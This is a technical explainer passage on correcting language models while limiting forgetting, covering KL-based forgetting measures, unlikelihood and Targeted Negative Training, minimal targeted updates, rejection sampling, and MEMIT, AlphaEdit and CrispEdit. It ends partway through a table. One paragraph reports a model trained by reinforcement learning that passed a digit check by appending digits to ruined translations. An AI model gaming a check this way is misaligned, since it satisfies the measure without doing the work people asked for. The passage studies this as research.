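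But even the highest values cover only the prompts that the developer chose. Mitchell and colleagues give an example from T5-large, a model with 770 million weights. After they edited it to name Opel as the maker of the Astra, it still correctly named Ford as the maker of the Mustang and Tesla as the maker of the Model S. But it also named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf, though it had named the right makers before the edit. They had trained their editing method to keep KL low on randomly chosen inputs, and they suggest that these inputs were too easy for the training to prevent such errors.

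### Does divergence predict forgetting?

So far, the divergence has served as a measure of change on unrelated inputs. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the divergence on the *new* task, where the model is supposed to change, predicts how much it forgets elsewhere. A developer could then estimate the forgetting without a retention set.

The study began by comparing two ways to train a model. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns from fixed example answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Such training is *on-policy*, meaning it uses answers from the model in its current state.

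Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, using the same prompts for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For mathematics and science, the example answers for supervised fine-tuning came from other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They tested each version on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering general knowledge, common sense, following instructions and programming.

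With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks stayed almost the same while the model improved at the new task, but with supervised fine-tuning they fell. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the old benchmarks. Larger versions of Qwen, with 7 and 14 billion weights, faced the same trade-off when they learned the science task by supervised fine-tuning.

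To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built an image classifier small enough to train many times. It first learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so a picture of an 8 could get the label "2". They then trained it further on the digits alone, in about 500 runs per method, and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

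For each possible predictor of forgetting, they fitted a quadratic curve and calculated R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in the weights, measured in three ways | 0.34–0.58 |

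Both training methods fell on the same curve for forward KL. The relation was weaker in the language models, with an R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

Longer training generally increases both KL and forgetting, so the two would correlate somewhat even if neither caused the other. But longer training also moves the weights further, and the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. An experiment in which the researchers chose the training labels gives better evidence. For each image, they calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the original network's, then drew labels from it for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement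 learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. The content of the training answers therefore mattered more than the training algorithm.

### Why on-policy training forgot less

If the original network splits most of its probability for the picture of an 8 between "8" and "6", reinforcement learning can leave that split alone, because both labels are even. In one of the supervised versions, the label for every even digit was "0", so the network had to move nearly all its probability to a label that had little before. Both networks end up equally accurate, but the supervised one has changed much more.

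Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to whichever perfectly accurate solution has the lowest reverse KL. They note that neural networks don't generally satisfy the proof's assumptions. The proof concerns reverse KL, but forward KL was the best predictor in their experiments, though only slightly better than reverse KL.

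Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it usually lowers the probability of wrong answers as well as raising that of right ones. Two more methods were tested on the science task to separate the two explanations. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and caused about as little forgetting as ordinary reinforcement learning. The other used fixed examples of both right and wrong answers and caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own answers.

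That advantage is less useful for correcting a single fact, where only one answer is right. An outdated model that gives "Andy" a probability of 0.10 will sometimes generate the right prime minister's name, and reinforcement learning can make that answer more common. If the probability is one in a million, the model will almost never generate the name, so reinforcement learning will rarely have a correct answer to reward.

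Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts older abilities, or whether the relation holds for the largest models. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) already uses KL on the training data as a stand-in for forgetting. In its tests, supervised fine-tuning produced the highest KL and the largest drops on general benchmarks, including 7.6 points on one set of mathematical word problems. But *GFT* tracks KL in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and reports the drops for a different model, Llama 3.2 3B, so its results don't directly test whether KL predicts forgetting.

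### A test with new documents

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, checked the relation in a setting closer to correcting outdated facts. They trained models on 5,000 invented news articles that changed facts about the world, or on 3,226 biomedical documents. For two of the models, they calculated the correlation between KL per token on the training documents and the loss of two older abilities.

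| Model | Training documents | Correlation with loss in following instructions | Correlation with loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the news articles, a higher KL divergence was associated with more forgetting, as *RL's Razor* predicts. But on the biomedical documents, it was associated with less forgetting in three of the four cases.

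Padmanabhan and colleagues note as a limitation that each correlation rests on only six trained versions of a model. With six points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant, and none of these is. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting overall, so there was less of it to predict. Still, an R² of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84, and if the true relation were that strong here, values such as −0.55 would be very unlikely. The results are a good reason not to rely on KL alone when the training material is a set of documents, though they don't show that the relation is absent.

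They also had each model rephrase the documents before training on them, to make the training text more like the model's own writing. This didn't reliably protect the older abilities. All four models followed instructions worse after training on the rephrased news articles than after training on the originals. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 85.5 to 75.5 with the original articles, and from 85.5 to 49.9 with the rephrased ones.

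This doesn't necessarily contradict Shenfeld and colleagues. When a model rephrases an article, the new facts are in its prompt. During training they aren't, so the model may give them a very low probability even when the rest of the wording is its own. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its answers from the same prompt that it trains on.

A single KL figure for the training data also can't show which abilities a model has lost. After ordinary fine-tuning on the news articles, Qwen2.5 7B lost 25.4 points in mathematics and 14.9 in following instructions, but only 1.4 on a set of varied reasoning tasks. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the largest losses tended to be in skills the model had gained after pretraining, when its developers taught it to follow instructions and solve problems. Across the benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later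 loss was 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. Both quantities include the score before fine-tuning, so noise in that score inflates the correlation somewhat. But the gains in mathematics, programming and following instructions were mostly 15 points or more, too large to be mainly noise.

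## What should the model say in place of the text a correction removes?

A correction that makes some text less probable has to make other text more probable, because the probabilities add up to 1. A classifier with two labels has only one alternative, so a spam filter that stops labelling a message "spam" will label it "not spam". But a text generator that stops using an insult might use a milder one, disagree politely, change the subject or write nonsense. The instruction "stop writing this" allows all of these, so the developer also has to decide what should replace the insult.

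### Training that only pushes probability down

Suppose that after "Your argument is", a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.60, "unclear" 0.30 and "stupid" 0.10, and a developer wants to remove "stupid". Two simple losses directly penalise the unwanted token's probability, p. *Negative likelihood* reverses ordinary training by minimising ln p. *Unlikelihood*, from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), minimises −ln(1 − p), which reaches zero when p does.

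Neither formula specifies how likely "wrong" or "unclear" should be. The table shows three ways to remove "stupid". One of them moves all the probability to "??", which the original model writes once in a million times. The last column is the reverse KL divergence from the original model.

| Model | "stupid" | "wrong" | "unclear" | "??" | Unlikelihood loss | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
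| Original | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.000001 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Other words keep their proportions | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Always "unclear" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Always "??" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 13.8 |

All three corrected models have an unlikelihood loss of zero, although one writes only question marks. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) make this argument against both losses in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*. They add that unlikelihood was less open-ended in its original use, where the training text supplied the correct token at the same position as the unwanted one. Researchers used it to reduce repetition by penalising words that had already appeared in the text, as *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes. A developer with only a list of the model's bad outputs has no correct token to supply.

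The training process then determines where the probability goes. With either loss, a gradient step on the model's raw scores raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. If "wrong" is twice as likely as "unclear", a step that raises the score for "unclear" by 0.3 raises the score for "wrong" by 0.6, which makes "wrong" about 2.7 times as likely as "unclear". *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, most of the probability removed from one of them by such a step goes to the others in that group. Many such steps could leave most of the probability on a single token. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) reports a similar collapse in a method that repeatedly recalculated its target from the model being trained. The model tended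 to end up writing the most frequent token, so the final method calculates the target once, from the original model.

Negative likelihood can severely damage a model when used alone. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) trained GPT-2 to have a higher loss on toxic posts from an internet forum. The average toxicity score of its continuations fell from 0.45 to 0.02, but its loss on ordinary web text rose from 4.3 to 15.3 nats per token. That is worse than giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability, which would produce a loss of 10.8.

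Developers therefore usually combine these losses with ordinary training on acceptable text. When Li and colleagues did this, toxicity fell just as far and the loss on ordinary text stayed at 4.2, but the loss on ordinary text that followed a toxic passage rose from 4.6 to 7.4. This is probably because the acceptable examples taught the model how to continue ordinary text but rarely covered what to write after toxic text. Disabling 12 of the 11,611 connections between the network's components barely raised either loss, but it lowered the toxicity score only to 0.33.

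### The minimal targeted update

Zhang and colleagues propose a definite answer to the question of where the probability should go. The *minimal targeted update* is the distribution closest to the original model's among those that never produce the unwanted output, with distance measured by reverse KL. If r is the total probability of all unwanted outputs, the solution is

P_new(x) = P(x) / (1 − r) for acceptable outputs, and 0 for unwanted ones

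In other words, the developer removes the unwanted outputs and scales up the rest by the same factor. The cost is

KL(P_new ‖ P) = −ln(1 − r)

Removing a token with a probability of 10% therefore gives a reverse KL of −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, as in the table's second row. Removing one with a probability of 50% gives 0.69 nats. Forward KL would be infinite in both cases, because the new model never produces a token that the original sometimes produced.

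Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, give a short proof that no other solution is closer. For any distribution Q that avoids the unwanted outputs,

KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ P_new) + KL(P_new ‖ P)

The last term measures the change that the correction requires, and the term before it measures any other change. For the model that always writes "unclear", the required change is 0.105 nats and the unnecessary change is 1.10 nats.

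This update preserves the relative odds of acceptable outputs. In Kim and colleagues' example, a model is 100 times as likely to say that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as in Africa. If both statements are acceptable, the ratio is still 100 after the update. For the same reason, the update preserves the model's other faults, including insults that are not on the list. If "idiotic" had a probability of 0.02, removing "stupid" raises it to 0.022.

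The update is also a poor way to correct a fact. In the outdated model from earlier, "Keir" has a probability of 0.80, and removing it raises "Andy" only from 0.10 to 0.50. Here the developer knows the right answer and can train the model on it directly. Ordinary fine-tuning aims for a probability of 1, while *SoFT* (2026) raises the wanted token only to a chosen level and keeps the original proportions among all the others. If that level is 0.90, "Keir" still has a probability of about 0.09. Zhang and colleagues accept that training on a right answer is natural for correcting facts, but consider it too prescriptive for insults, which have many good replacements.

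### Single tokens and whole texts

The formula for the minimal targeted update works for any kind of output, so a developer can apply it to each next-token distribution or to the distribution over whole texts. These two choices can give very different results. Suppose a model begins a text with token A or token B, with equal probability, and writes something unwanted 90% of the time after A but never after B.

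| Method | A, then unwanted text | A, then acceptable text | B | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0 |
| Remove whole texts and rescale | 0% | 9% | 91% | 0.60 |
| Remove tokens and rescale at each step | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.15 |

If the correction is applied to whole texts, the acceptable share is 5% + 50% = 55%, so the probability of A falls to 5/55, or about 9%, and the cost is −ln 0.55, or 0.60 nats. The token-by-token method leaves the probability of A at 50%, because A is not itself unwanted. It then has to remove 90% of the probability after A, which costs −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats, in half of all texts. This makes acceptable texts that begin with A as common as those that begin with B, though they were originally a tenth as common.

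*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule that token-by-token removal divides a text's original probability by the share of probability that survived at each step, so it favours texts with steps where little survived. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) shows the same effect with three random binary digits, exactly one of which must be a 1. The strings 001, 010 and 100 should each have a probability of 1/3, but removing invalid digits one at a time gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

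Kim and colleagues give a more natural example, in which a developer bans the word "malaria". Conditioning on whole texts makes the model less likely to begin a sentence with "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of", because such a sentence often ends with the banned word. Token-by-token removal leaves that opening as common as before, and the model then has to finish the sentence with something else, which may well make it false.

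However, a developer won't always want the solution with the lower KL. Suppose A is the name of a minority group, and the model often insults the group after mentioning it. Conditioning on whole texts removes most mentions of the group along with the insults. Xu and colleagues found this side effect in detoxified models, where it was harmful. Token-by-token removal would keep the mentions and change only what follows. If the user's prompt already names the group, this difference disappears, although later choices in the text raise the same problem.

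Whole-text conditioning is also hard to calculate. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that an exact method must multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model will finish with an acceptable text after choosing that token. In the example, that is 0.5 × 0.1 for A and 0.5 × 1 for B. For a real model, calculating this chance requires adding up the probabilities of a vast number of continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical.

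Kim and colleagues prove that no language model can always compute the ideal distribution efficiently unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists consider false. They imagine a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a checker that accepts only correct solutions. A model with the ideal distribution would write only solvable puzzles, so you could tell from its probabilities whether any given puzzle has a solution. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good approximations for ordinary corrections.

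### Targeted Negative Training

In Zhang and colleagues' method, *Targeted Negative Training* (TNT), the developer first has the original model generate texts and labels the unwanted tokens. At each labelled token, the training target is the original next-token distribution with that token removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. At every other token, the target is the original distribution. Training minimises the exact divergence between the corrected model's distribution and the target at every position.

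They tested TNT on T5-base, a model that is tiny by current standards, with 220 million weights. They trained one version to summarise news articles and another to reply to online comments. An automatic check flagged 21.3% of the summaries for naming a person, place or other entity that the article didn't mention. Another flagged 8.2% of the replies as toxic. The table compares methods at settings that reduced these rates by at least 75%. BLEU measures word overlap with the original model's outputs, and the last two columns count obvious new errors. The negative likelihood and unlikelihood methods also included ordinary training on the acceptable tokens.

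| Task and method | Flagged | BLEU | Identical to original | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies, original model | 8.2% | 100 | 100% | 16 | 4 |
| Replies, negative likelihood | 1.8% | 13.6 | 2.1% | 287 | 136 |
| Replies, unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 20.4% | 23 | 1,122 |
| Replies, TNT (most similar version) | 1.9% | 61.1 | 40.1% | 33 | 3 |
| Summaries, original model | 21.3% | 100 | 100% | 76 | 0 |
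| Summaries, negative likelihood | 3.1% | 32.8 | 1.5% | 1,297 | 92 |
| Summaries, unlikelihood | 3.4% | 50.3 | 8.2% | 127 | 324 |
| Summaries, TNT | 3.7% | 49.2 | 7.3% | 99 | 67 |

On replies, TNT was clearly better than unlikelihood training, whose 1,122 stray question marks show probability moving to tokens nobody intended. On summaries, TNT's outputs had fewer obvious errors than unlikelihood's but were no more similar to the original model's. This version of TNT matched the original distribution only at the unwanted tokens and used ordinary training elsewhere. Versions that matched the full distribution everywhere changed the model less but had trouble reaching the largest reductions in unwanted text.

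Even the best result is far from a minimal update. These tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so removing a token the model wasn't going to pick doesn't change its choice. A perfect token-by-token update would therefore have left about 92% of replies exactly as they were, because that is the share that wasn't flagged, while TNT left 40% unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the summary test on a version of PaLM 2 with 1 billion weights. When the rate of invented names was reduced by up to 50%, TNT kept the summaries closer to the originals than the other methods did. It was hard to lower the rate further with TNT. The other methods did lower it further, but with many more obvious errors.

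A cruder alternative is to drop the bad examples from the training data and fine-tune the model on the rest. For T5-base, this lowered the rate of flagged summaries only from 21.3% to 13.6% but changed 93% of the summaries. Zhang and colleagues point out that filtering also discards the good text in the dropped examples.

TNT also has practical drawbacks, since it needs labels for individual tokens and the original model has to run alongside the new one throughout training. But developers can add corrections for newly discovered faults later and in any order, because setting one token's probability to zero and rescaling doesn't interfere with doing the same to another.

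Later work has concentrated on outputs too rare to turn up in a sample. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers a bad output's probability only when the model generates it, which happens less often as training succeeds. They train a second model to find bad outputs that the first might still write, then use negative likelihood to suppress them. At the same time, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty guides what the first model writes instead.

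Zhao and colleagues tested their method on two-token continuations of "This man is a", which are short enough to calculate the total probability of swear words exactly. That probability soon stopped falling under ordinary reinforcement learning, but under their method it kept falling to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. The method also gave a better trade-off in models with 135 million and 1 billion weights. But it optimises a reward, so unlike the minimal targeted update, it doesn't aim to preserve the original proportions among acceptable texts.

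### Training towards the whole-text target

*Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) had already used the same target for whole texts. Its method needs only a yes-or-no check of each finished text, so nobody has to label tokens. The model being trained generates several texts for each prompt. A text that fails the check gets a weight of zero, and one that passes gets its target probability divided by its current probability. The model then trains on each text in proportion to its weight.

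In the example with A and B, every acceptable text starts with a weight of 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If the model later writes one of them twice as often as it should, that text's weight falls to 0.5. The lower weight keeps the model from settling on a single acceptable answer. The reward in ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't prevent this, because it is the same for every text that passes the check.

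Korbak and colleagues tried both approaches on small models, and also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. One task was to translate English sentences into French with numbers as digits, so that "two" became "2" instead of "deux". The original model did this in 0.6% of its translations, and their method raised the share to about 70% with almost no loss of translation quality. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to add all the digits at the end of each translation, which passed the check but ruined the translation. With the KL penalty, the model stayed so close to the original that it hardly improved.

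In a second task, the model had to write Python functions that ran without errors. Korbak and colleagues' method raised the share of working functions from about 40% to 65% and kept their usual length and complexity. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced shorter functions, which offer fewer chances for mistakes. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty produced simple, repetitive ones. All three methods produced working functions more often than the original model did, so the faults of the last two showed only when their functions were compared with the original model's in other respects, such as length and complexity.

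With this method, about 30% of translations and 35% of functions still failed the check. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it, so there is no direct comparison with TNT. Like ordinary reinforcement learning, the method depends on the model sometimes producing acceptable text.

*NFT* (2025) avoids part of this problem in mathematics by also learning from wrong answers. A model's outputs are a mixture of right and wrong answers, so a developer who knows the distribution of all outputs and the success rate can use the distribution of wrong answers to work out the distribution of right ones, which is the same whole-text target.

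### Filtering instead of training

A developer can reach the whole-text target exactly, without changing any weights, by using *rejection sampling*. The original model writes drafts until one passes a program's check. Discarding the unacceptable drafts doesn't change how common the acceptable ones are relative to one another, so the accepted texts follow the minimal targeted update.

Filtering takes extra computation every time someone uses the model. In the example with A and B, 55% of drafts pass, so the model writes an average of 1/0.55, or about 1.8, drafts per text. The KL divergence of the update is −ln of the acceptance rate, so when the divergence is small, filtering takes little extra computation. If 1% of drafts are unwanted, the model writes only about 1% more drafts, but filtering still requires checking every draft.

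Filtering needs many drafts when acceptable text is rare. Kim and colleagues required 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, to contain the word "amazing". Only 0.23% of drafts did, or about one in 435. Their solution, GUARD, first trains the model towards the whole-text target with a method related to Korbak and colleagues', then filters its drafts. This raised the acceptance rate to 41.6%, or about 2.4 drafts per accepted text. The accepted texts were about as varied as those from filtering alone.

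A prompt asking for the word "amazing" also raised the acceptance rate, but the resulting texts were less varied and tended to use the word near the beginning. They all passed the check, so the acceptance rate alone wouldn't have shown the difference.

Filtering guarantees that no text that fails the check reaches the user. Fine-tuning can't guarantee this, because ordinary training never lowers a token's probability to exactly zero. But a filter still passes any bad text that its checker misses. The user also has to wait for a complete draft, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter.

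### A limit on lost story quality

Filtering doesn't guarantee that the replacement text is any good. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, filtered injuries out of computer-written stories, it set a numerical limit on how much quality the stories could lose (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*). A generator wrote the next sentence of a story, and a classifier rejected any sentence whose injury score was above a threshold. A lower threshold is safer but rejects more harmless sentences, so the researchers wanted the lowest one that would not noticeably harm the stories.

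The researchers asked contractors to compare pairs of unfiltered continuations of the same story and choose the better one, with a tie counting as half a win for each. From these judgments, they could estimate how filtered sentences would fare against unfiltered ones at any threshold, without collecting new ratings for each threshold. A preference rate of 50% would mean no loss of quality. They chose the lowest threshold at which the bottom of the rate's 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%.

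The thresholds were very strict, at scores of about 0.2%, and the filter rejected 50% to 60% of drafts. Ziegler and colleagues checked the estimates directly by comparing filtered and unfiltered sentences for 5,000 stories. If the generator couldn't produce an acceptable sentence in 100 attempts, they counted the comparison as a loss. With the final classifier, contractors preferred the filtered sentence 49.4% of the time (± 0.7 points).

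The filter therefore changed the distribution of sentences considerably but lowered average quality only slightly. Redwood also used a KL limit of 0.5 nats to choose among trained classifiers. For a single prompt, that limit would allow the filter to reject up to 39% of drafts, and it doesn't measure whether the remaining drafts are good. The preference rate measures quality directly, but only for stories like the ones in the test.

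The preference rate can also hide serious damage to a few stories. If the filter ruined 4% of stories completely and left the rest just as good, the rate would be 0.96 × 50%, or 48%. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* shows what such a failure could look like. In one example from the project, with a looser threshold of 0.8%, the model had to continue a scene about a nuclear bomb, and the only draft that passed the filter was an author's note saying that this was the writer's first attempt at fan fiction.

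## How is a limit on forgetting built into training?

A *forgetting limit* is a stated maximum for how much unrelated behaviour may change or get worse. Redwood could meet its limit by adjusting a filter's threshold. A developer who changes the weights has to build the limit into training and decide what to measure, where in the network to measure it, and on which text.

### Penalties and constraints

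Let L be the loss on the correction, and let D measure how far unrelated behaviour has moved, for example as the KL divergence from the original model on a retention set. A *penalty* adds the two together:

minimise L + λD

A *constraint* keeps them apart:

minimise L, subject to D ≤ ε

The weight on divergence in the training loss is λ. If λ is 10, a change that adds 0.1 nats of divergence lowers the total loss only if it reduces the correction loss by more than 1 nat. The maximum divergence allowed is ε, however much exceeding it would reduce the correction loss.

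The difference matters most when a correction is hard. Suppose training can reach only three models, and λ is 10.

| Model | Divergence | Easy correction: loss | Loss plus penalty | Hard correction: loss | Loss plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Small change | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Large change | 0.20 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

The penalty selects the small change for the easy correction and, for the hard one, the large change, which causes four times as much divergence. A constraint with ε = 0.05 selects the small change both times, but the hard correction then fails, because a loss of 5.0 means the new answer has a probability of only 0.7%. A hard correction therefore causes more forgetting under a fixed penalty and may not work under a fixed constraint.

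Gradient descent can't directly obey a constraint on a network's outputs. The usual workaround is *Lagrangian relaxation*, which replaces the constraint with a penalty whose price changes during training. In the version that De Cao and colleagues use, training looks for

min over the weights, max over α ≥ 0, of L + α(D − ε)

The developer chooses ε, the maximum amount of forgetting allowed, and training adjusts α, the weight on the forgetting penalty, to try to stay within it. While the measured forgetting D is above ε, each step raises α, which penalizes forgetting more heavily. When D is below ε, each step lowers α towards zero, and training concentrates on the correction. However, D may still be above ε when training stops, and it is usually estimated from a small random batch.

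### Limiting the change in the weights

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, began with a constraint on behaviour. They wanted the average loss on all unmodified facts to rise by no more than a small amount δ. Checking this during training was too expensive, so they limited the weights instead:

minimise L(θ), subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the new ones. The version that worked most reliably limits the largest change in any single weight. This limit is easy to enforce exactly. After each training step, the program resets any weight that has moved past the limit to the nearest allowed value.

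One test of such a limit used BERT-Base, which could recall 50.5% of the facts in a large collection after training on them. Fine-tuning its last layer on 32 changed facts without a limit taught it 82.5% of the changes but reduced its accuracy on the other facts to 1.1%. With a limit, it learned 77.8% of the changes and kept an accuracy of 43.4% on the other facts. Changing more facts did more damage, even with a limit. After 512 changes, accuracy on the unmodified facts was 21.1% when fine-tuning the best of the three layers compared.

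Zhu and colleagues chose δ, the maximum change per weight, to give the best average of the two accuracies. They had not decided in advance how much forgetting was acceptable, so their constraint worked as a setting for the trade-off. It is also hard to tell how much forgetting a given δ allows. The method assumes that a small enough change in the weights causes only a small change in the loss, but the size of the change in loss depends on the network and on the direction of the weight change.

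### Limiting the change in the outputs

De Cao and colleagues limited how much the model's outputs could change. Their method, KnowledgeEditor, is a second network that takes a correction as input and computes a change to the model's weights. While training it, they required the KL divergence between the original and corrected models' outputs, summed over a sample of other inputs, to stay below a margin m.

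A very small margin at the start might have made it impossible for the editor to succeed, so training began with a loose margin that was multiplied by 0.8 whenever more than 90% of corrections succeeded on validation data. The margin fell from 0.1 to 0.001 for fact-checking, which takes about 21 reductions, and from 0.001 to 0.00001 for question answering.

The same editor kept about 98% of other outputs under the output limit, but only 45% to 47% when the limit was on the distance between the old and new weights instead (see the earlier table). In fact-checking, about 99% of corrections succeeded with either limit, but the weight-limited version reversed more than half of the labels it should have left alone, and its accuracy fell by 35% of the original level.

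This is strong evidence against relying on weight distance in that editor, but it doesn't show that every weight limit fails. In the same tests, the method from Zhu and colleagues left 92.9% to 99.4% of other outputs unchanged. That method measures distance differently and stops as soon as the answer changes, while the editor makes its whole change at once. The editor had also learned to change the label for rephrasings of the claim, and did so 99% of the time. It probably learned a broad change that affected unrelated claims too.

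The output limit also has gaps. For question answering, De Cao and colleagues calculated the divergence only over the answers that beam search found. They also enforced the limit only while training the editor. When the editor later makes a new correction, it computes a weight change without checking that the divergence stays within the margin.

### Limiting the change inside the network

MEMIT protects old facts at the layers it edits with the penalty described earlier, in which λ is the price of disturbing a sample of other inputs. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, derive the exact solution:

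Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of the edited facts, and R contains the shifts the edits require in the layer's output. C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over the sampled inputs, so it measures how heavily ordinary text uses each key direction. Multiplying by the inverse makes the weight change small in heavily used directions.

Suppose each key has only two numbers and ordinary text mostly uses the first, so C₀ is 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. The edited fact has the key (1, 1). The table shows how much of the edit's intended shift reaches three prompts.

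| Method | Edited prompt, key (1, 1) | Common kind of prompt, key (1, 0) | Rare kind of prompt, key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified rank-one edit | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| MEMIT | 91% | 1% | 90% |
| Projection | 100% | 0% | 100% |

MEMIT almost completely protects the common prompt, but it disturbs the rare one more than the simplified edit does. Its edit is also slightly incomplete, because it uses a penalty that sacrifices some of the edit's success to preserve other behaviour.

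The last row shows the idea behind AlphaEdit, which replaces MEMIT's penalty with a constraint. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, multiply the weight change by a matrix P that removes every direction the old facts use. For any old fact with key k₀, the product Pk₀ is zero, so

(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀

The edit is restricted to directions orthogonal to all the old keys, which form the *null space* of those keys. For the old keys, the layer therefore returns exactly what it returned before, however large the edit.

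The method only approximately meets the proof's conditions. Nobody can list the keys of everything a model knows, so Fang and colleagues use a sample of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. They measure how much the sample's keys use each direction. Almost no direction has a value of exactly zero, so they treat values below 0.01 as zero. Edits can therefore still slightly disturb even the sampled facts.

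After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 67.9% on CounterFact's test of related facts, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% for the unedited model. AlphaEdit's drop from the unedited score doesn't contradict the proof, because few of the tested facts are likely to be in the Wikipedia sample. The tested subjects also resemble the edited ones, so their keys probably overlap with the keys of the edits.

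Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same score, 69.0%, and then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the most in the original tests, but deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also harmed reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and the model's ability to refuse unsafe requests. Suresh and Hariharan point out that AlphaEdit computes the null space once, from a fixed sample, and that this space is limited. All later edits share it. AlphaEdit protects earlier edits from later ones only with a penalty, so edits can still interfere with one another.

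### Using directions that barely affect the output

Keeping a layer's output the same is stricter than necessary, because a change in it may have no effect on later layers. *CrispEdit* instead restricts training to weight changes that hardly alter the model's final predictions.

The method relies on *curvature*, which describes how fast the divergence grows as the weights move in a given direction. For a small weight change Δθ,

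D ≈ ½ Δθᵀ G Δθ

where the matrix G contains the curvature in every direction. *CrispEdit* defines D with a general formula called a Bregman divergence. For next-token prediction, this formula works out to the forward KL divergence at each token of the sample text.

Large networks are sensitive to weight changes in relatively few directions. The procedure estimates G on sample text, finds the most sensitive directions, and removes them from every gradient before updating the weights. *CrispEdit* proves that, within one layer, every change AlphaEdit's exact constraint allows also has zero curvature, so a curvature constraint allows at least those same changes.

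The full matrix G is far too large to store, so the method ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's part of G with two much smaller matrices. It also keeps some directions whose curvature is low but not zero. In the final procedure, the developer chooses what share of the total curvature to remove instead of setting the original limit, D ≤ ε, so the procedure doesn't guarantee that forgetting stays below any particular amount.

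The table shows how Llama 3 8B performed after 3,000 edits from ZsRE, when it had to write its own answers. The edit success figures are for questions asked without surrounding context.

| Version | Edit success | Academic knowledge | Following instructions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.9% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 73.5% |
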